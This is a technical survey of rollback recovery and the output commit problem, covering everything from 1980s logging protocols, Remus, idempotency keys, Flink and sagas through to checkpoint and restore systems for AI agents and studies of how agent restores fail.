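Suppose P has a bug that occurs only if an order arrives while P is updating its stock list. At 53, an order arrives during an update and overwrites the address of some data that P will need later. P pays correctly at 54 and crashes at 56, when it tries to use the address. Save-work requires P to save its state or log the order's arrival before paying. If P saves its state, it restarts with the bad address and crashes again. If it logs the arrival, it replays the order at the same point in the update, overwrites the address and crashes again. If P had done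 neither, the order would probably have arrived at a different moment on the rerun and caused no trouble, but the payment would not have been safe to release.

Under their second rule, Lose-work, a program is therefore guaranteed a chance to recover from such a fault only if it never saves on a dangerous path. To find the dangerous paths, one works backward from the crash through the steps the program could have taken, marking a step if every possible continuation from it is already marked. An event that could turn out differently next time usually stops the marking, because a different outcome could avoid the crash.

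Some nondeterministic events, however, are likely to turn out the same way after a rollback. Lowell and colleagues call these events fixed, such as what a user types or whether the disk is full, and distinguish them from transient ones, such as message order or a clock reading. A user who typed a fatal command will probably type it again. The rule therefore also marks a step if a fixed event that follows it could lead to the crash. Designers can't apply the rule directly because nobody has a complete list of a program's future crashes, but it shows which recovery methods are at risk.

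Methods that log everything are the most exposed to these faults. Lowell and colleagues point out that sender-based logging and Targon/32, the commercial system described earlier, are certain to prevent recovery from them. Exact replay lets a system release output quickly after a machine crash, but it also repeats the bug.

#### Measuring the conflict

Lowell and colleagues put errors into the source code of two programs, the text editor nvi and the database postgres, to find out how often a program saves its state between a fault and the crash. They used seven kinds of error, including missing lines, uninitialised variables and corrupted data, and collected about 50 crashes for each kind. Both programs saved their state just before each output.

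The editor saved after the fault in 37% of crashes, and the database in 33%. As a check, the team switched the error off during recovery and tried to finish the run. The programs recovered in every case where they had not saved after the fault, and in no others. The rate of saving after the fault depended heavily on the kind of error. It was 83% for the editor and 92% for the database when the error corrupted the heap, the memory in which a program keeps its long-lived data, but 4% and 6% for uninitialised variables. Damage to long-lived data presumably goes unnoticed for longer, which gives the program more time to save it.

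Lowell and colleagues then estimated how often the two rules conflict across all crashes caused by application bugs. Chandra and Chen had earlier found that only 5 to 15% of the bugs in the developers' logs for Apache, GNOME and MySQL depended on transient events. The rest would recur on any rerun. If a rerun can avoid at most 15% of crashes, and saving prevents recovery in about 35% of those, recovery can succeed in at most about 10% of all crashes. They concluded that Save-work and Lose-work appear to conflict in the remaining 90%.

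That figure overstates the role of output. As Lowell and colleagues acknowledge, a bug that recurs on every rerun defeats recovery even in a program that never saves anything after its start. Saves made between the fault and the crash account for about 35% of the 5 to 15% of crashes that a rerun could have cured, or roughly 2 to 5% of all crashes from application bugs. The true share is somewhat higher, because the experiment could not count saves made after the unlucky event but before the fault took effect, but it can't exceed 15%.

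The estimate also applies the proportions from one set of programs to two others, a step Lowell and colleagues call somewhat questionable. It treats a share of reported bugs as a share of crashes, so a bug that strikes daily counts the same as one that strikes once a year. The experiment more firmly supports the conclusions that restarting from saved state rarely cures an application's own bugs, and that saving before output prevents recovery in about a third of the few cases where restarting could work.

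Recovery worked better after faults in the operating system. Lowell and colleagues caused 350 crashes of each program by injecting errors into the operating system, and recovery failed after 15% of the editor's crashes and 3% of the database's. Many of these faults stop the machine before they damage the program's data, so they behave much like fail-stop failures. The editor probably did worse because it made almost ten times as many requests to the operating system per second as the database in these tests.

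In a further 7 to 9% of the runs with errors in the programs themselves, nothing crashed but the output was wrong. The output commit rule does not protect against this. If P follows the rule but pays the wrong seller, recovery will restore a state in which P paid the wrong seller.

Lowell and colleagues suggest that programs check their data for damage immediately before saving, save only what they can't recompute, and save less often. These measures need the programmer's help. The researchers conclude that a system can hide machine crashes without such help, but not failures caused by bugs.

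### Output as the reason to log

The same study measured the overhead of following Save-work when only crashes matter. Lowell and colleagues ran four programs under seven protocols, saving either to disk or to reliable memory.

In the text editor, nearly every keystroke changes the screen and so produces an output. Saving before each output took 7,939 saves in one session and slowed the editor by 44% when the saves went to disk. When the system logged the keystrokes and saved only if an unlogged nondeterministic event had occurred, it needed 3 saves, and the slowdown fell to 12%. With reliable memory the overhead was 1% or less either way, so logging mattered only when saving was slow.

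The result was different for a scientific simulation that ran across four machines and exchanged many messages but produced hardly any output. The best protocol had all processes save together when one of them needed to release an output. It made only 10 saves and slowed the simulation by 12% when saving to reliable memory. Every protocol without this coordination, including those that logged messages, made more than 6,000 saves and slowed it by at least 73%. With saves going to disk, even the coordinated protocol slowed the simulation by 252%.

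Both results fit the conclusion Elnozahy and colleagues reached in 2002, that the case for message logging now rested on output. Logging let a system release output and record input efficiently, which systems that only took checkpoints could not do. A 2-second wait hardly matters at the end of a long computation that prints its answer once, but a program that answers customers all day would add that wait to every answer.

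## 1987 to 2024: delaying, deduplicating and compensating output

Even a single computer can break the output commit rule. Suppose the payment program P writes "invoice paid" to a file and then instructs the bank to pay 500 euros. Writing to disk immediately is slow, so the operating system usually keeps new data in memory for a few seconds, and the instruction can go out before the record reaches the disk. If the power fails in between, the bank pays, but P's file still shows the invoice as unpaid.

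Working systems follow the rule, or limit the damage from breaking it, in four ways. They delay the output until the state that produced it is safe, let the receiver discard duplicates, have the receiver hold prepared output until a final commit, or release the output early and compensate if the work later fails.

### Waiting for the disk

P could pause after every write until the data is on disk, but this is slow. In *Rethink the Sync*, Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2006) ran a benchmark that creates, changes and deletes thousands of small files. It ran more than a hundred times slower with these pauses than with their own method, external synchrony.

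Under external synchrony, the operating system lets a program continue immediately after a write, but holds back the program's screen and network output until the data is on disk. An outside observer can't distinguish this from a computer that paused at every write. Nightingale and colleagues took the idea from fault-tolerance research, citing the output commit problem as an example.

The operating system has to work out which output depends on which write:

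- When a process writes to a file, the system marks the process as dependent on that write.
- If another process on the same computer reads something the first one produced, the mark passes to the reader.
- The system can't see individual reads and writes in shared memory, so it assumes that every process with access to the memory is using it all the time.
- If a process makes a request whose effects the system can't track, the system stops the process until the disk has caught up.

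These marks follow Lamport's happened-before relation within one computer. The system also uses them to decide when to write to disk. While no output is waiting, it writes every five seconds, in large, efficient batches. As soon as some output depends on unwritten data, it starts a write.

On the small-file benchmark, external synchrony performed within 7% of the usual fast but unsafe setting. On a web server with 50 simultaneous connections, its throughput was within 8%. The average time to fetch a file smaller than 1 KB rose from 64 to 97 milliseconds, while the largest files took about as long as before. The added 33 milliseconds is below the 50 milliseconds commonly cited as the delay people notice.

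A database normally has to write each transaction to disk before replying, because the client might act on the reply. External synchrony treats a client on the same computer as inside the system, so the database can reply first and only what the client later sends out has to wait. In a test with one such client, the database completed three times as many transactions as it did when it managed its own disk writes. The advantage shrank as more clients joined and disappeared at 32, since the database could then combine the writes of different clients itself.

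The method needs nothing from the receiver, but it tracks dependencies on one computer only, so a message to any other machine counts as output, even if that machine could roll back. It also protects files but not running programs, so after a crash P restarts with only what it had written to its files. If the power fails after the disk write but before the release, the held output is lost, and P's file shows a payment that the bank was never told to make. This is the usual risk of recording an action before taking it.

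### Holding back a whole machine's output

A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, including its operating system. Cully, Lefebvre and colleagues, in *Remus*, applied the output commit rule to such machines in 2008, so that the programs inside needed no changes. A second physical computer holds an up-to-date copy of the protected machine's state in its memory. Up to 40 times a second, Remus does the following:

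1. It pauses the virtual machine, copies the memory that has changed since the last checkpoint into a buffer, and lets the machine run on.
2. It sends the buffer to the backup computer.
3. The backup confirms that it has the complete checkpoint, including any disk writes.
4. Remus releases the network packets that the virtual machine produced before that checkpoint.

If the first computer fails, the backup starts the virtual machine from the last complete checkpoint. Remus doesn't replay events, so the machine may behave differently the second time. This is harmless because nobody outside has seen any output from the lost period. Packets that Remus never released look like ordinary network losses, and the usual network software resends lost packets.

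Cully and colleagues tested this by cutting the network connection at each of the four stages while the machine compiled a Linux kernel and displayed graphics on another computer. The backup took over within about a second each time.

The overhead depends on the type of work. The table shows the slowdown for compiling the kernel and the checkpoint rate that Remus actually reached in a test of an online shop.

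| Checkpoints per second requested | Added time for compiling | Checkpoints per second reached in the shop test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 9.98 |
| 20 | 52% | 16.38 |
| 30 | 80% | 20.25 |
| 40 | 103% | 23.34 |

Compiling sends almost nothing over the network, so it gains nothing from frequent checkpoints, and each one slows it down. The web server ran at just over a quarter of its normal speed at every setting, mainly because its output was delayed. It changed memory so quickly that copying the changes sometimes took more than 100 milliseconds.

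On average, a packet waits half an interval for the next checkpoint, then waits for the copying to finish. At 23 checkpoints per second, the interval is 43 milliseconds. If copying takes the full interval, the average wait is about 65 milliseconds. A customer whose browser makes ten requests one after another would wait an extra 0.65 seconds. Large transfers are also slower, because Remus delays the acknowledgements that tell the other side to send more.

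Remus tolerates the fail-stop failure of one computer, but it copies the effects of software bugs to the backup along with everything else. If every link between the two computers fails while both keep running, each treats the other as crashed. The first carries on unprotected and the backup starts its own copy, so both copies can send payments. Cully and colleagues provide no mechanism to stop one of them, and note that the usual voting methods are hard to apply with only two computers.

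An "undo send" button in an email program uses the same delay to guard against a person's mistake instead of a crash. Gmail can hold a message for 5 to 30 seconds, while the sender can still cancel it. The receiver doesn't have to do anything, but the sender can't cancel the message once it has left. Most people won't accept a delay of hours, so the sender can fix a wrong address they notice immediately, but not a wrong figure that a colleague finds the next day.

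### Letting the receiver discard repeats

Delaying output doesn't show whether an instruction was sent just before a crash. Many payment services therefore let the sender attach an identifier, called an idempotency key, to a request, so that it is safe to resend one that may already have arrived. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a balance to 500 euros is idempotent. Adding 500 euros is not, but the key makes it safe to repeat.

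A payment with a key works as follows:

1. P generates a random key and writes it to stable storage, together with the details of the payment.
2. P sends the payment request and the key to the bank.
3. The bank looks for the key in its records. If the key is new, the bank makes the payment and saves the key, the request and the result.
4. If P crashes before it records the reply, it restarts, finds its note and sends the same request with the same key.
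5. The bank finds the key, makes no new payment and returns the saved result.

The order of the first two steps matters because generating a random key is a nondeterministic event. If P restarted without having saved the key, it would generate a different one, and the bank would pay again. The key is therefore a determinant that must reach stable storage before P sends the output. P could avoid saving the key by deriving it from the invoice number, which is the same on every rerun. But if P pays the invoice in two equal instalments, the key must also include the instalment number, or the bank will treat the second payment as a repeat of the first and ignore it.

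The bank has to save the key and make the ledger entry in one indivisible step. Otherwise it can crash between the two and face the same uncertainty as P. If it passes the payment on to another company, that company has to recognise repeats as well. Two copies of the request may also arrive at the same time, so the bank has to delay or refuse one while it processes the other.

#### When the request changes

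Suppose P crashes after sending the request for 500 euros, and a credit note for 50 euros arrives before it retries. The amount due is now 450 euros. If P reuses the old key, a bank that compares the new request with the saved one returns an error, and P can then check what happened to the first request. A bank that doesn't compare them returns the saved result, and P records a payment of 450 euros where the ledger shows 500. If P generates a new key, the bank pays 450 euros on top of the 500.

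The key therefore protects against repeating the same request, but not against a rerun that decides to send a different one. To prevent that, P has to log the request before sending it and resend exactly what it logged. The credit note can then lead to a separate refund.

#### When the key expires

Keeping every key forever would be expensive, so a bank might delete keys after 24 hours. Suppose P crashes on Friday and restarts on Monday. P resends the request, the bank no longer has the key, and it pays a second time. P can avoid this by checking the age of its note and, if it is more than 24 hours old, searching the bank's list of past payments instead of resending.

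Gray's numbered actions didn't need an expiry date because the receiver stored only the last number. That works if one sender's requests arrive in order. Payment requests come from many machines at once and in any order, so payment interfaces use a separate random key for each request, and the list of keys keeps growing.

If the bank saved "insufficient funds" under the key, resending the request returns the same answer even after the account has enough money, so P needs a new key to try again. Using a new key is safe after a clear refusal but not after a timeout, because the first request may still go through.

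### Committing output with a snapshot

Stream processors such as Apache Flink run programs that never finish, like one that checks every card payment for fraud. A program consists of operators, each of which receives records, updates its own state and passes results to the next. Many copies of an operator may run in parallel. The input usually comes from a system that keeps old records and can resend them.

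In *CheckMate* (2024), Siachamis, Psarakis and colleagues report that virtually all production stream processors that promise to process each record exactly once use a variant of Flink's coordinated checkpoints, which extend Chandy and Lamport's snapshots. The operators that read the input save their position in it and send out markers. An operator with several input channels holds back the records that follow the marker on each channel until markers have arrived on all of them. It then saves its state, sends markers onward and reads from all channels again. In Chandy and Lamport's algorithm, it would save its state at the first marker.

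Blocking the channels means the snapshot doesn't need to include any messages. The receiver's state already reflects everything sent before the marker, and the receiver hasn't yet processed anything sent after it. After a crash, all operators return to the last complete snapshot and the input resumes from the saved position.

Suppose an operator adds up a supplier's payments, and its total is 1,000 euros at the last snapshot. It then processes payments of 300 and 200 euros, publishes a total of 1,500 and crashes. After recovery it restarts from 1,000, processes both payments again and correctly arrives at 1,500, but it also publishes the total a second time. Siachamis and colleagues distinguish exactly-once processing from exactly-once output, and a snapshot alone provides only the first.

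To provide exactly-once output as well, Flink can combine the snapshot with a transaction at the receiver:

1. The last operator opens a transaction in the receiving system, for example a database, and writes its output there. Readers can't see it yet.
2. When a marker arrives, the operator finishes writing, asks the receiver to hold the transaction ready, and saves the transaction's identifier in the snapshot. It opens a new transaction for later output.
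3. Once every operator has saved its state, the snapshot is complete, and the coordinator announces this.
4. The operator tells the receiver to commit the transaction, which makes the output visible.

If the system crashes before the snapshot completes, the receiver discards the transaction and the rerun produces the output again. If it crashes afterward, the restored operator finds the identifier in the snapshot and repeats the commit. This extends the tentative and permanent checkpoints of the 1980s protocols to the output.

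Here the receiver has to hide prepared output, keep it if the sender crashes, and accept a repeated commit without harm, which is more than recognising a key. Printers and email servers can't do this. Output also has to wait for the next snapshot to complete. With a snapshot every minute, this adds an average of 30 seconds plus the time the snapshot takes.

The method fails if the receiver cancels a transaction before Flink commits it. Kafka, a messaging system that commonly receives Flink's output, cancels transactions that stay open beyond a time limit. If Flink is down for longer than that, it restarts from a snapshot that treats the output as written, although Kafka has discarded it. Programs that read from Kafka must also be set to read only committed records, because otherwise they may act on output that Flink later withdraws.

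### The domino effect in stream processors

According to Siachamis and colleagues, the preference for coordinated checkpoints rested on practitioners' anecdotes, so they compared a coordinated, an uncoordinated and a communication-induced protocol. They used their own test system because Flink depends so heavily on coordination that they would have had to rewrite almost all of it. The uncoordinated protocol logged the messages between operators. The communication-induced protocol was the one by Hélary and colleagues that Alvisi's group had also tested. They ran four queries from a standard benchmark modelled on an online auction site, using 5 to 100 workers, and one query with a feedback loop. Each run lasted 60 seconds and, in most tests, included one failure.

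With evenly distributed work, coordinated checkpointing performed best. On three of the four auction queries, it matched the maximum throughput of a system without checkpoints until the number of workers reached 70. Uncoordinated checkpointing was about 10% slower. Communication-induced checkpointing fell below half the normal throughput with many workers. The table shows the main reason for this and the share of checkpoints that recovery could not use.

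| Measure | Coordinated | Uncoordinated | Communication-induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message traffic with 50 workers, relative to no checkpoints | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.01 | 2.49 to 2.58 |
| Unusable checkpoints with 50 workers | 0% | 0 to 3% | 0 to 4% |
| Unusable checkpoints in the query with a loop | can't run | 1.4% | 1.6 to 1.7% |

No experiment produced a domino effect. The four auction queries avoided it because their records flow only one way, while the domino effect between P and Q needed messages in both directions. If an operator rolls back, the operators after it may have to roll back too, but their rollbacks don't affect the operators before them. If every operator saves its state every 5 seconds, the operators directly after the failed one go back at most about 5 seconds further than it did, the next ones at most about another 5 seconds, and the rollback ends at the last operator.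 The unusable checkpoints were presumably recent ones that recovery had to skip because of these rollbacks.

The query with a loop is more informative because a domino effect was possible there. None appeared, but the evidence is one query, run on 5 and 10 workers for less than a minute before the failure. Siachamis and colleagues say some extreme case might still produce one.

The communication-induced protocol guards against the domino effect, which was barely a risk in these programs. It made about as many checkpoints as the uncoordinated protocol, so it rarely had to force one. Its overhead came from the information it attached to every message, which grows with the number of operators. In the older tests by Alvisi and colleagues, the problem had been the forced checkpoints.

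Coordinated checkpointing did worst when some workers had much more to do than others. Siachamis and colleagues sent 10%, 20% and then 30% of the records to a few popular items. At half the maximum load, each increase raised the delay and the checkpoint time by at least a factor of ten. A busy worker passes on its marker late, and the operators after it block their other channels while they wait. The other two protocols handled the uneven load much better. The coordinated protocol could not handle the loop, because an operator in the loop would wait for a marker that it had to send itself.

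Since 2020, Flink has offered a variant that saves the waiting records with the snapshot instead of blocking the channels, but *CheckMate* compared only the basic protocols. *StreamGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness in scientific data processing. Its workers save independently while they compute, and met their real-time deadlines even with very frequent failures, whereas Flink missed deadlines at high failure rates and large scales. That comparison comes from StreamGuard's own developers.

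Siachamis and colleagues measured only the processing of records, not exactly-once output, where coordination has a further advantage. Once a snapshot is complete, the last operator can commit its output. Without coordination, it would first have to find out whether the operators before it had saved enough to recover everything the output depends on.

### Sagas

A hotel, an airline and a car rental company are unlikely to hold prepared bookings for each other while a customer decides. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) dealt with this kind of problem in databases. Some transactions take hours or days, and a database normally locks everything a transaction touches until it ends, so other transactions have to wait. Long transactions also deadlock more often. In an analysis by Gray that the paper cites, deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of transaction size.

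Their solution is to split the long transaction into a series of short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. They call the series a saga. For each step Tᵢ except the last, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction Cᵢ, which offsets it. The system guarantees that one of two sequences runs:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, for some j smaller than n,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

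Suppose a customer books a flight, a hotel room and a car, and no car is available. The table shows the airline's and the hotel's records.

| Step | Seats booked | Rooms booked |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 12 |
| T₁ books a seat | 41 | 12 |
| T₂ books a room | 41 | 13 |
| Another customer books a seat | 42 | 13 |
| T₃ finds no car and fails | 42 | 13 |
| C₂ cancels the room | 42 | 12 |
| C₁ cancels the seat | 41 | 12 |

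Restoring the old number, 40, would have erased the other customer's booking, so C₁ subtracts one seat instead. Unlike a rollback, a compensation is a new action that takes account of what has happened since.

To survive crashes, the system logs each step, along with the name of its compensation and any data the compensation will need. After a crash it reads the log, finds the last step that hasn't been compensated and works backward from there. The code for the compensations also has to be in stable storage. A database can undo an ordinary transaction from its log alone, but a saga that booked hotel rooms can't be undone if the program that cancels them is lost.

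Alternatively, the system can recover forward by saving the program's state before every step and restarting from the step that the crash interrupted. This needs no compensations, but every step has to succeed eventually, so it doesn't help a customer who wants a car when none are available. It suits a bank that adds interest to all its accounts, where an error in one account doesn't affect the others.

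#### Where compensation fails

Compensations can contain bugs. If cancelling the room always crashes, the system can neither finish the saga nor undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest trying a second, differently written version of the compensation, as recovery blocks do. Otherwise a person has to repair the compensation, which they consider inelegant but practical because the saga holds no locks while it waits.

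Garcia-Molina and Salem propose compensating for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem, and for a cheque by telling the bank to stop payment. Some actions have no compensation, and they note that it may be impossible to undo the firing of a missile. Even the first two compensations work only if they arrive before the reader acts on the letter or someone cashes the cheque. A hotel may also charge for cancelling. Compensation therefore requires the receiver to offer an action that offsets the first one, and to keep it available for long enough.

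Other people can also see the intermediate states. If the flight had only 42 seats, the airline would have turned away a third customer who asked for one before C₁ ran, and the flight would then have left with an empty seat. Sagas leave other customers' transactions alone. The alternative is to undo the work of everyone who saw the temporary booking, which is the cascade that Gray avoided by hiding unfinished changes. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* argues that standard database recovery can't accommodate long transactions for this reason.

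The domino effect can also occur in a saga whose steps run in parallel. Garcia-Molina and Salem give an example in which the main process saves its state, runs T₁ and then starts a second process. The second process runs T₄, saves its state and begins T₅. If the system then crashes, the main process returns to the state it saved before T₁. The second process did not exist at that point, so its own saved state is useless. They call this cascading rollback and cite Randell's work on it. The problem is easier to handle in a saga because processes depend on each other only where one starts another or waits for it to finish. The system can log these events and calculate a usable set of saved states.

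### An email store that goes back in time

Compensation can also follow a rollback. *Undo for Operators* (2003), by Aaron Brown and David Patterson, describes an email store that lets administrators recover from mistakes, such as installing a faulty filter that damages mail. Software in front of the mail server records incoming mail and users' requests before they reach it. When something goes wrong, the administrator returns the server's storage to an earlier state, fixes the problem, and has the system replay the recorded mail and requests.

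Exact replay would bring back the damage, as it does with the software bugs that Lowell and colleagues studied. Brown and Patterson want the rerun to come out differently, but then it may contradict what users have already seen. Suppose Anna read a message on Monday, and on Tuesday the administrator rolls the system back to Sunday and adds a virus filter. During the replay, the filter removes the message.

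The system can't make Anna unread the message, so it compares the results of the replay with what users originally saw and, where the difference matters, puts a note in the mailbox explaining the change. This works for email because people are used to mail arriving late or out of order and can understand an explanation, but they also have to be willing to accept it. The explanation doesn't help if Anna has already acted on the original message, and the store has no control over copies she forwarded elsewhere.

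### Recording every completed step

Programmers who combine these methods by hand have to write a lot of recovery code. Durable execution engines such as Temporal handle much of it. The programmer writes the booking as an ordinary program that calls three steps, and the engine saves the result of each step to a database. If the machine crashes after the hotel booking, the engine restarts the program from the beginning on another machine. When the program calls the flight and hotel steps again, the engine returns their saved results instead of rebooking. It then runs the car step, which has no saved result.

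This is a new form of pessimistic message logging in which the results of steps are the determinants. It also relies on the piecewise deterministic assumption, so a program that reads the clock directly to decide whether to book a hotel may depart from the log during replay. Engines therefore provide their own clock and random number functions, which save their results. Changing the program can cause the same problem. If a developer moves the hotel before the flight while a booking is under way, the replayed steps no longer match the log. Temporal detects the mismatch and reports an error, and the developer has to keep the old code path for bookings that have already started.

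The engine can't perform an action and record it in a single step. If the machine crashes before the engine saves the hotel's confirmation, Temporal by default runs the step again, so the hotel may receive two bookings. The programmer can prevent this by sending an idempotency key that is built from the booking's identifier and the step number and stays the same on every attempt. If the hotel doesn't accept keys, the programmer can tell the engine to try only once, but a crash may then leave the result unknown.

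Durable execution also supports sagas. When the car booking fails, the program calls the steps that cancel the room and the seat, and the engine completes them even if a crash interrupts them. These steps also need keys, because a repeated cancellation could subtract two seats. Garcia-Molina and Salem described the core of such an engine in 1987. In their simplest design, a saga is a file that lists the steps in order, and its only state is the number of the current step. A user could start a long job and go home, and the system would finish it as long as every step eventually succeeded when retried.

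## From 2024: checkpoints for a single AI agent

In the travel booking, a programmer decided in advance that the hotel step follows the flight step. In an AI agent, a language model chooses the next step while the agent runs. The agent's program sends the conversation so far to the model, whose output contains a tool call, such as a command to edit a file. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. Each round of this loop is one step.

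Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, write a step as

u ~ π(c)

(s′, o) = T(s, u)

c′ = U(c, u, o)

where c is the conversation and s is the environment in which the agent works. The first line draws the model's output u at random from the probabilities that the model π assigns to possible outputs. The second line runs the tool, which changes the environment to s′ and returns an observation o. The third adds u and o to the conversation.

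Some parts of the environment are harder to restore than others. Files are easy to copy, but running programs, such as databases, also hold data in memory. Outside services, such as a bank or a mail server, don't roll back at all.

Suppose an agent has to repair a security flaw in a web application, and works as follows:

| Step | Tool call | What changes besides the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start a test database | Running programs |
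| 2 | Patch the faulty file | Files |
| 3 | Run the tests, which pass | Nothing |
| 4 | Send the file to the company's release service | An outside service |

### Three recovery boundaries

The recovery boundary is the part of an agent's state that its checkpoint saves and restores. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve checkpoint systems and found three kinds of boundary. Frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, save the conversation and the progress of the work. Coding assistants save the files in the workspace (the project's folder). Sandbox services save the whole sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine where the agent runs its commands. The table describes five of the twelve systems.

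| System | What it saves | When it saves | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending work | After every round of scheduled work | Files and running programs |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | By default, when a task finishes | Files and running programs |
| Cline | All workspace files, linked to a position in the conversation | After file changes and terminal commands | Running programs and files elsewhere |
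| Hermes | Workspace files | Before file changes and commands it recognises as destructive | Running programs, files over 10 MB and most of the conversation |
| E2B | The sandbox's files and memory, including running programs | When the developer's code requests it | Anything kept outside the sandbox |

None of the five can restore an outside service. The effect of the other omissions depends on what fails. If the sandbox disappears after step 3, LangGraph restores a conversation in which the agent has patched the file and passed the tests, but a new sandbox built from the original template contains the old file and no database. The agent may then go straight to step 4 and release the code with the flaw still in it.

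E2B would restore the patched file and the database. But if the conversation is kept by a framework on another machine, the developer has to save it separately and match it to the right snapshot.

By default, CrewAI saves when a task finishes, so a crash near the end of a two-hour task loses almost two hours of work. Developers can choose to save after every model call instead. Hermes saves each folder at most once per exchange with the user, so the user can't return to a point between two edits in the same exchange.

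### Consistency inside one agent

An agent that never communicates with other agents can still violate consistency. Wu, Li and colleagues treat each part that can change on its own as a process, so the conversation is one process and the files are another. A command to edit a file is a message from the conversation to the files, and test output is a message back.

In one of their examples, recovery restores the conversation from after a successful test but the files from before the fix. In the sample task, these are the conversation after step 3 and the files before step 2. The conversation then contains a genuine test result from a version of the file that was not restored. This is the impossible case in the classical theory, a message received but never sent.

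Ordinary use of existing tools can produce this state. Cline lets the user restore the files and keep the current conversation. Hermes restores the chosen copy of the files but removes only the latest exchange from the conversation. If a Hermes user asked for a patch, then tests, then a summary, returning to the checkpoint before the patch would remove only the summary from the conversation.

The opposite combination, newer files with an older conversation, is also inconsistent. The agent has no record of the edits it already made, so it may make them again. Adding the same line to a configuration file twice can break the program that reads it.

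This problem is easier to prevent than the one between P and Q. An agent normally does nothing while it waits for the model, so no command is running and no message is in transit. A checkpoint of the conversation and files at that moment is consistent, without markers or an extra pause. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, saves the files after every step, together with the conversation from the same point. If programs are still running in the background, the system has to freeze them while it saves.

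The domino effect is also unlikely here. A conversation grows only at its end, so a system that keeps the whole text can recover any earlier version by cutting off the rest. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *DeltaBox* that going back took almost no work when agents worked only with text. Each saved copy of the files therefore has a matching conversation, unless the framework has replaced older messages with a summary. The mismatches come from restoring the files without the conversation, or the conversation without the files.

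### Sampling the model again

Restoring a consistent state doesn't guarantee that the agent will repeat what it did before. LangGraph reruns everything after the restored checkpoint, including model and tool calls. If the last checkpoint is from before step 2, the model may write a different patch the second time or classify the file as safe.

A sampled output is a nondeterministic event, so the piecewise deterministic assumption fails when a framework samples the model again instead of reading the first output from a log.

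Setting a model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most probable next piece of text, doesn't make agents repeatable in practice. Zhuang and colleagues ran 82 tasks three times each at temperature 0, with two models and four strategies for handling failed attempts. The three runs all succeeded or all failed in only 490 of the 656 combinations of task, model and strategy (74.7%). The possible sources of variation they list include tool results, the timing of file operations and the agent's own decisions. One strategy added a safety monitor, which made the results less stable.

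To restore exact replay, a system has to record both the model's output u and the tool's observation o at every step, as Zhuang and colleagues' AgentRewind does. When AgentRewind restores a run, it takes earlier model outputs from the log without contacting the model's provider, and returns earlier tool results without running the tools. It restores files separately, since a recorded reply of "file saved" doesn't put the file back on disk.

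*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the log outside the agent, in a proxy between the agent and the model that stores every request and reply. Crab doesn't save the agent's memory at every step, so after a crash the agent may restart from step 2 while the files are restored from step 3. The agent then repeats its old requests, and the proxy answers them from the log until the agent has caught up. Completed commands don't run again.

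This is pessimistic logging, and its log writes slow an agent much less than a program that receives thousands of messages a second. In Wu, Chang and colleagues' recordings of command-line work, the median step took 3.34 seconds. Two log writes of 5 milliseconds each, the illustrative figure from the payment example, would add 0.3% to that time.

The log has to stay intact when everything else rolls back. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an operating layer beneath agents, a restore keeps the historical records of model calls and external effects. *Resume Means Resume* proposes a machine-checked contract for what a framework should promise when it saves, interrupts and resumes an agent. Its accompanying layer, REMIT, records irreversible tool effects for use after a restore. *ACRFence* (2026) also records these effects, and after a restore it either returns the recorded response or requires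 an explicit new branch. REMIT works inside the software that does the saving, so its developers have to measure whether every action passes through it.

### How often a restore goes wrong

Research on agents has paid more attention to storing information than to recovering from errors. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep state between tasks and called rollback "the rarest capability". They describe their collection as a map of the field rather than a complete count.

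Wu, Li and colleagues measured how often restores cause problems. They took 347 tasks from two benchmarks, covering command-line work, databases and a simulated household, and ran each on all five systems in the table above. This gave 1,735 executions, all with the model DeepSeek-v4. For each execution they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for several kinds of failure:

- Missing internal state means that the checkpoint left out something the agent needs, such as the patched file.
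- Inconsistent captured state means that the restored parts come from different moments, such as a test result with an older file.
- Outdated outside facts are facts that changed after the checkpoint. An agent might restore a list of employees that includes someone who has since left, and send that person a confidential document.
- Divergent replay means that a rerun from the same state produced a different result that could affect the outcome of the task.

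The table shows the share of executions with each failure, calculated from the study's counts.

| System | Missing internal state | Inconsistent captured state | Outdated outside facts | Divergent replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% |
| All five | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% |

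The overall figures depend heavily on which systems the study included. Inconsistent state, for example, appeared in about 70% of executions with the two coding assistants and in none with the other systems. Saving the whole sandbox removed the two internal failures, but divergent replay still occurred in half the executions because a copy of the sandbox doesn't contain the model's next output.

Wu, Li and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the systems save at different times. E2B has no automatic checkpoint schedule, so the researchers saved after every completed tool call. CrewAI's checkpoints came from the start of the task, before the agent had looked at any outside information, which explains its 0% for outdated facts.

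AI agents did most of the analysis. They reconstructed the events in each execution, proposed possible failures and tested them by restoring the checkpoint. In a manual check, 98.7% of the failures they reported were real, and they had missed almost none.

The figure for divergent replay is probably the easiest to misread, because a rerun that takes another route isn't necessarily wrong. If the files and the conversation have both been restored and nobody outside saw the first attempt, a different patch is as legitimate as the original. Divergence does harm when something that survives the restore depends on the first attempt. The study also reran each execution three times, which gives more opportunity for divergence than the single rerun after a crash. Crash recovery would also normally start from the latest checkpoint, which leaves less work to repeat than a random one.

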